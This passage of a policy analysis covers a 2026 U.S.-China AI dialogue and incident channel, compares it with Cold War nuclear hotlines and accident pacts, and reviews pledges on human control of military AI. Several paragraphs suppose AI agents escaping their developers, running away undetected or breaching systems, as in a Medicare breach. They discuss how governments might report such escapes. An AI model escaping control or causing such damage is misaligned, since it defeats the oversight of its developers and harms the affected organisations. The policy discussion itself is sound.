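Late on Friday, September 25, the White House nonetheless published a fact sheet announcing an agreement on AI, which China's State Council confirmed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

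| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

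The two versions commit the governments to the same things. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's official English text did not adopt it. The agreement covers AI in general, whichever term is used.

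Trump's and Greer's remarks can be reconciled with the fact sheet, because Trump could agree to a dialogue and a communication channel without either country having to change what it builds. His claim about China's position is more doubtful, since Xi had publicly called for human control of AI and Trump had not. Xi did have reasons to sound responsible, however. Looser chip controls were among his main requests that week, and a general call for human control commits China to nothing that anyone could check.

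The two governments also differed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When a reporter asked on September 28 whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed it but said that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

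### Whether the November round took place

On November 10, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent described his goals for the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

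The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is less clear whether their officials held the promised round of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention a session either. The presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected in September. That would resemble the private talk between presidents that Kissinger and Allison proposed in 2023, but it would be a poor setting for comparing methods of testing models.

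Trump had wanted no guardrails in September, but after the Shenzhen summit he spoke of joint ones. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. American officials described only one guardrail in any detail. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

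In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the narrower promise but break the broader one. The Pentagon had made drone swarms one of its priority AI projects in January, so it has a reason to prefer the narrower version.

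Either version would go beyond the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments published the Lima commitment, but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen includes only Xi's general statement that AI should remain under human control, with nothing about military decisions. As with the Lima promise, neither country could easily check the other's compliance.

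### How the channel compares with a hotline and a limit

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have likened the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was a teleprinter link. It let the two leaders communicate in an emergency but did not limit their weapons. The AI channel has a similar purpose, but details of how it will work are still missing.

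| | Nuclear hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, 2026 | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | In an emergency, as either leader judges | After an "incident", which neither text defines | When a project nears an agreed threshold |
| Who runs it | Staff on duty day and night | Not public | Inspectors or national agencies |
| What follows a message | Prompt delivery to the other leader | Not public | A halt, or a penalty for refusing one |
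| Who has to supply the facts | Governments | Mostly companies | Companies and inspectors |
| Verification | None needed | None announced | Essential |
| Effect on the race | None directly | None directly | Slows or stops it |

The 1963 U.S.-Soviet hotline agreement required each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly, and the line opened about ten weeks after the signing. More than seven weeks after the Washington summit, Washington and Beijing still had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled some of this in private.

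"Incident" is the hardest term to define. Bessent wanted each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But a Chinese open-weight model might run on a criminal's computer in a third country without its developer's knowledge. An American agent might escape but damage only American companies, and Washington could treat that as a domestic matter. A low threshold would give both governments too many trivial alerts, while a high one might delay the first warning until after the damage.

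A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent than the hotline. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That promise was practical because governments kept close watch over their own warheads. AI companies usually learn about a runaway agent before their government does, and sometimes they learn late, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, so Washington and Beijing can't warn each other about an incident that a company hasn't yet reported to its own government.

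Governments would also have reasons to keep quiet. Warning China that an American agent had escaped would reveal what the agent could do and which laboratory had weak security. If China seemed not to have noticed, officials might prefer to wait. The channel should work best when the other side is about to discover the intrusion anyway, because a government that stayed silent would then look guilty. RAND's players had wanted a private line to Beijing for that situation.

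The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had ordered a cyberattack could also blame a rogue agent. Washington could make its account more believable by sending Beijing the technical details needed to find the agent and shut it down, since few attackers would hand over the means to defeat their own attack.

A limit on development would need everything the channel needs, plus an agreed measure of AI's abilities or computing power, inspections, and consequences for cheating. None of that appears in either government's text. The exchange on testing could help make a limit possible, because two countries can't agree on a threshold until they measure models in similar ways. But if Rasser is right that Washington has no trusted process for evaluating its own leading models, it would have trouble offering China one as best practice.

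### How hawks and advocates of restraint read the result

Hawks had little reason to object, because the agreement left the competition intact. Bessent said the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and he called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Kratsios worried about where talks might lead. The hawks have a case on that point, because once two governments meet regularly about the dangers of AI, each new incident will bring pressure to agree on more.

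Advocates of restraint got a small part of what they wanted. At the UN Security Council on September 23, Amodei had proposed starting with narrow rules that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that others were keeping their promises, and a global alert system would come last. Trump and Xi began with alerts and left out the other two steps. Alerts were the easiest to start with because a country can send a warning without accepting new rules or letting in inspectors.

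Sarah Kreps, who had argued in 2025 that a faster but more transparent race might be safer, doubted that much more would follow soon. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cites more hopeful analysts, who thought the new channel would matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce.

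AI company leaders proposed more than either government did. In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead, and Sam Altman also slowed OpenAI's development. On November 30, according to The Next Web, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, though he thought the measure they suggested was easy to game.

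The diplomatic opening may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and are expected to discuss the tariff cuts and the trade truce there.
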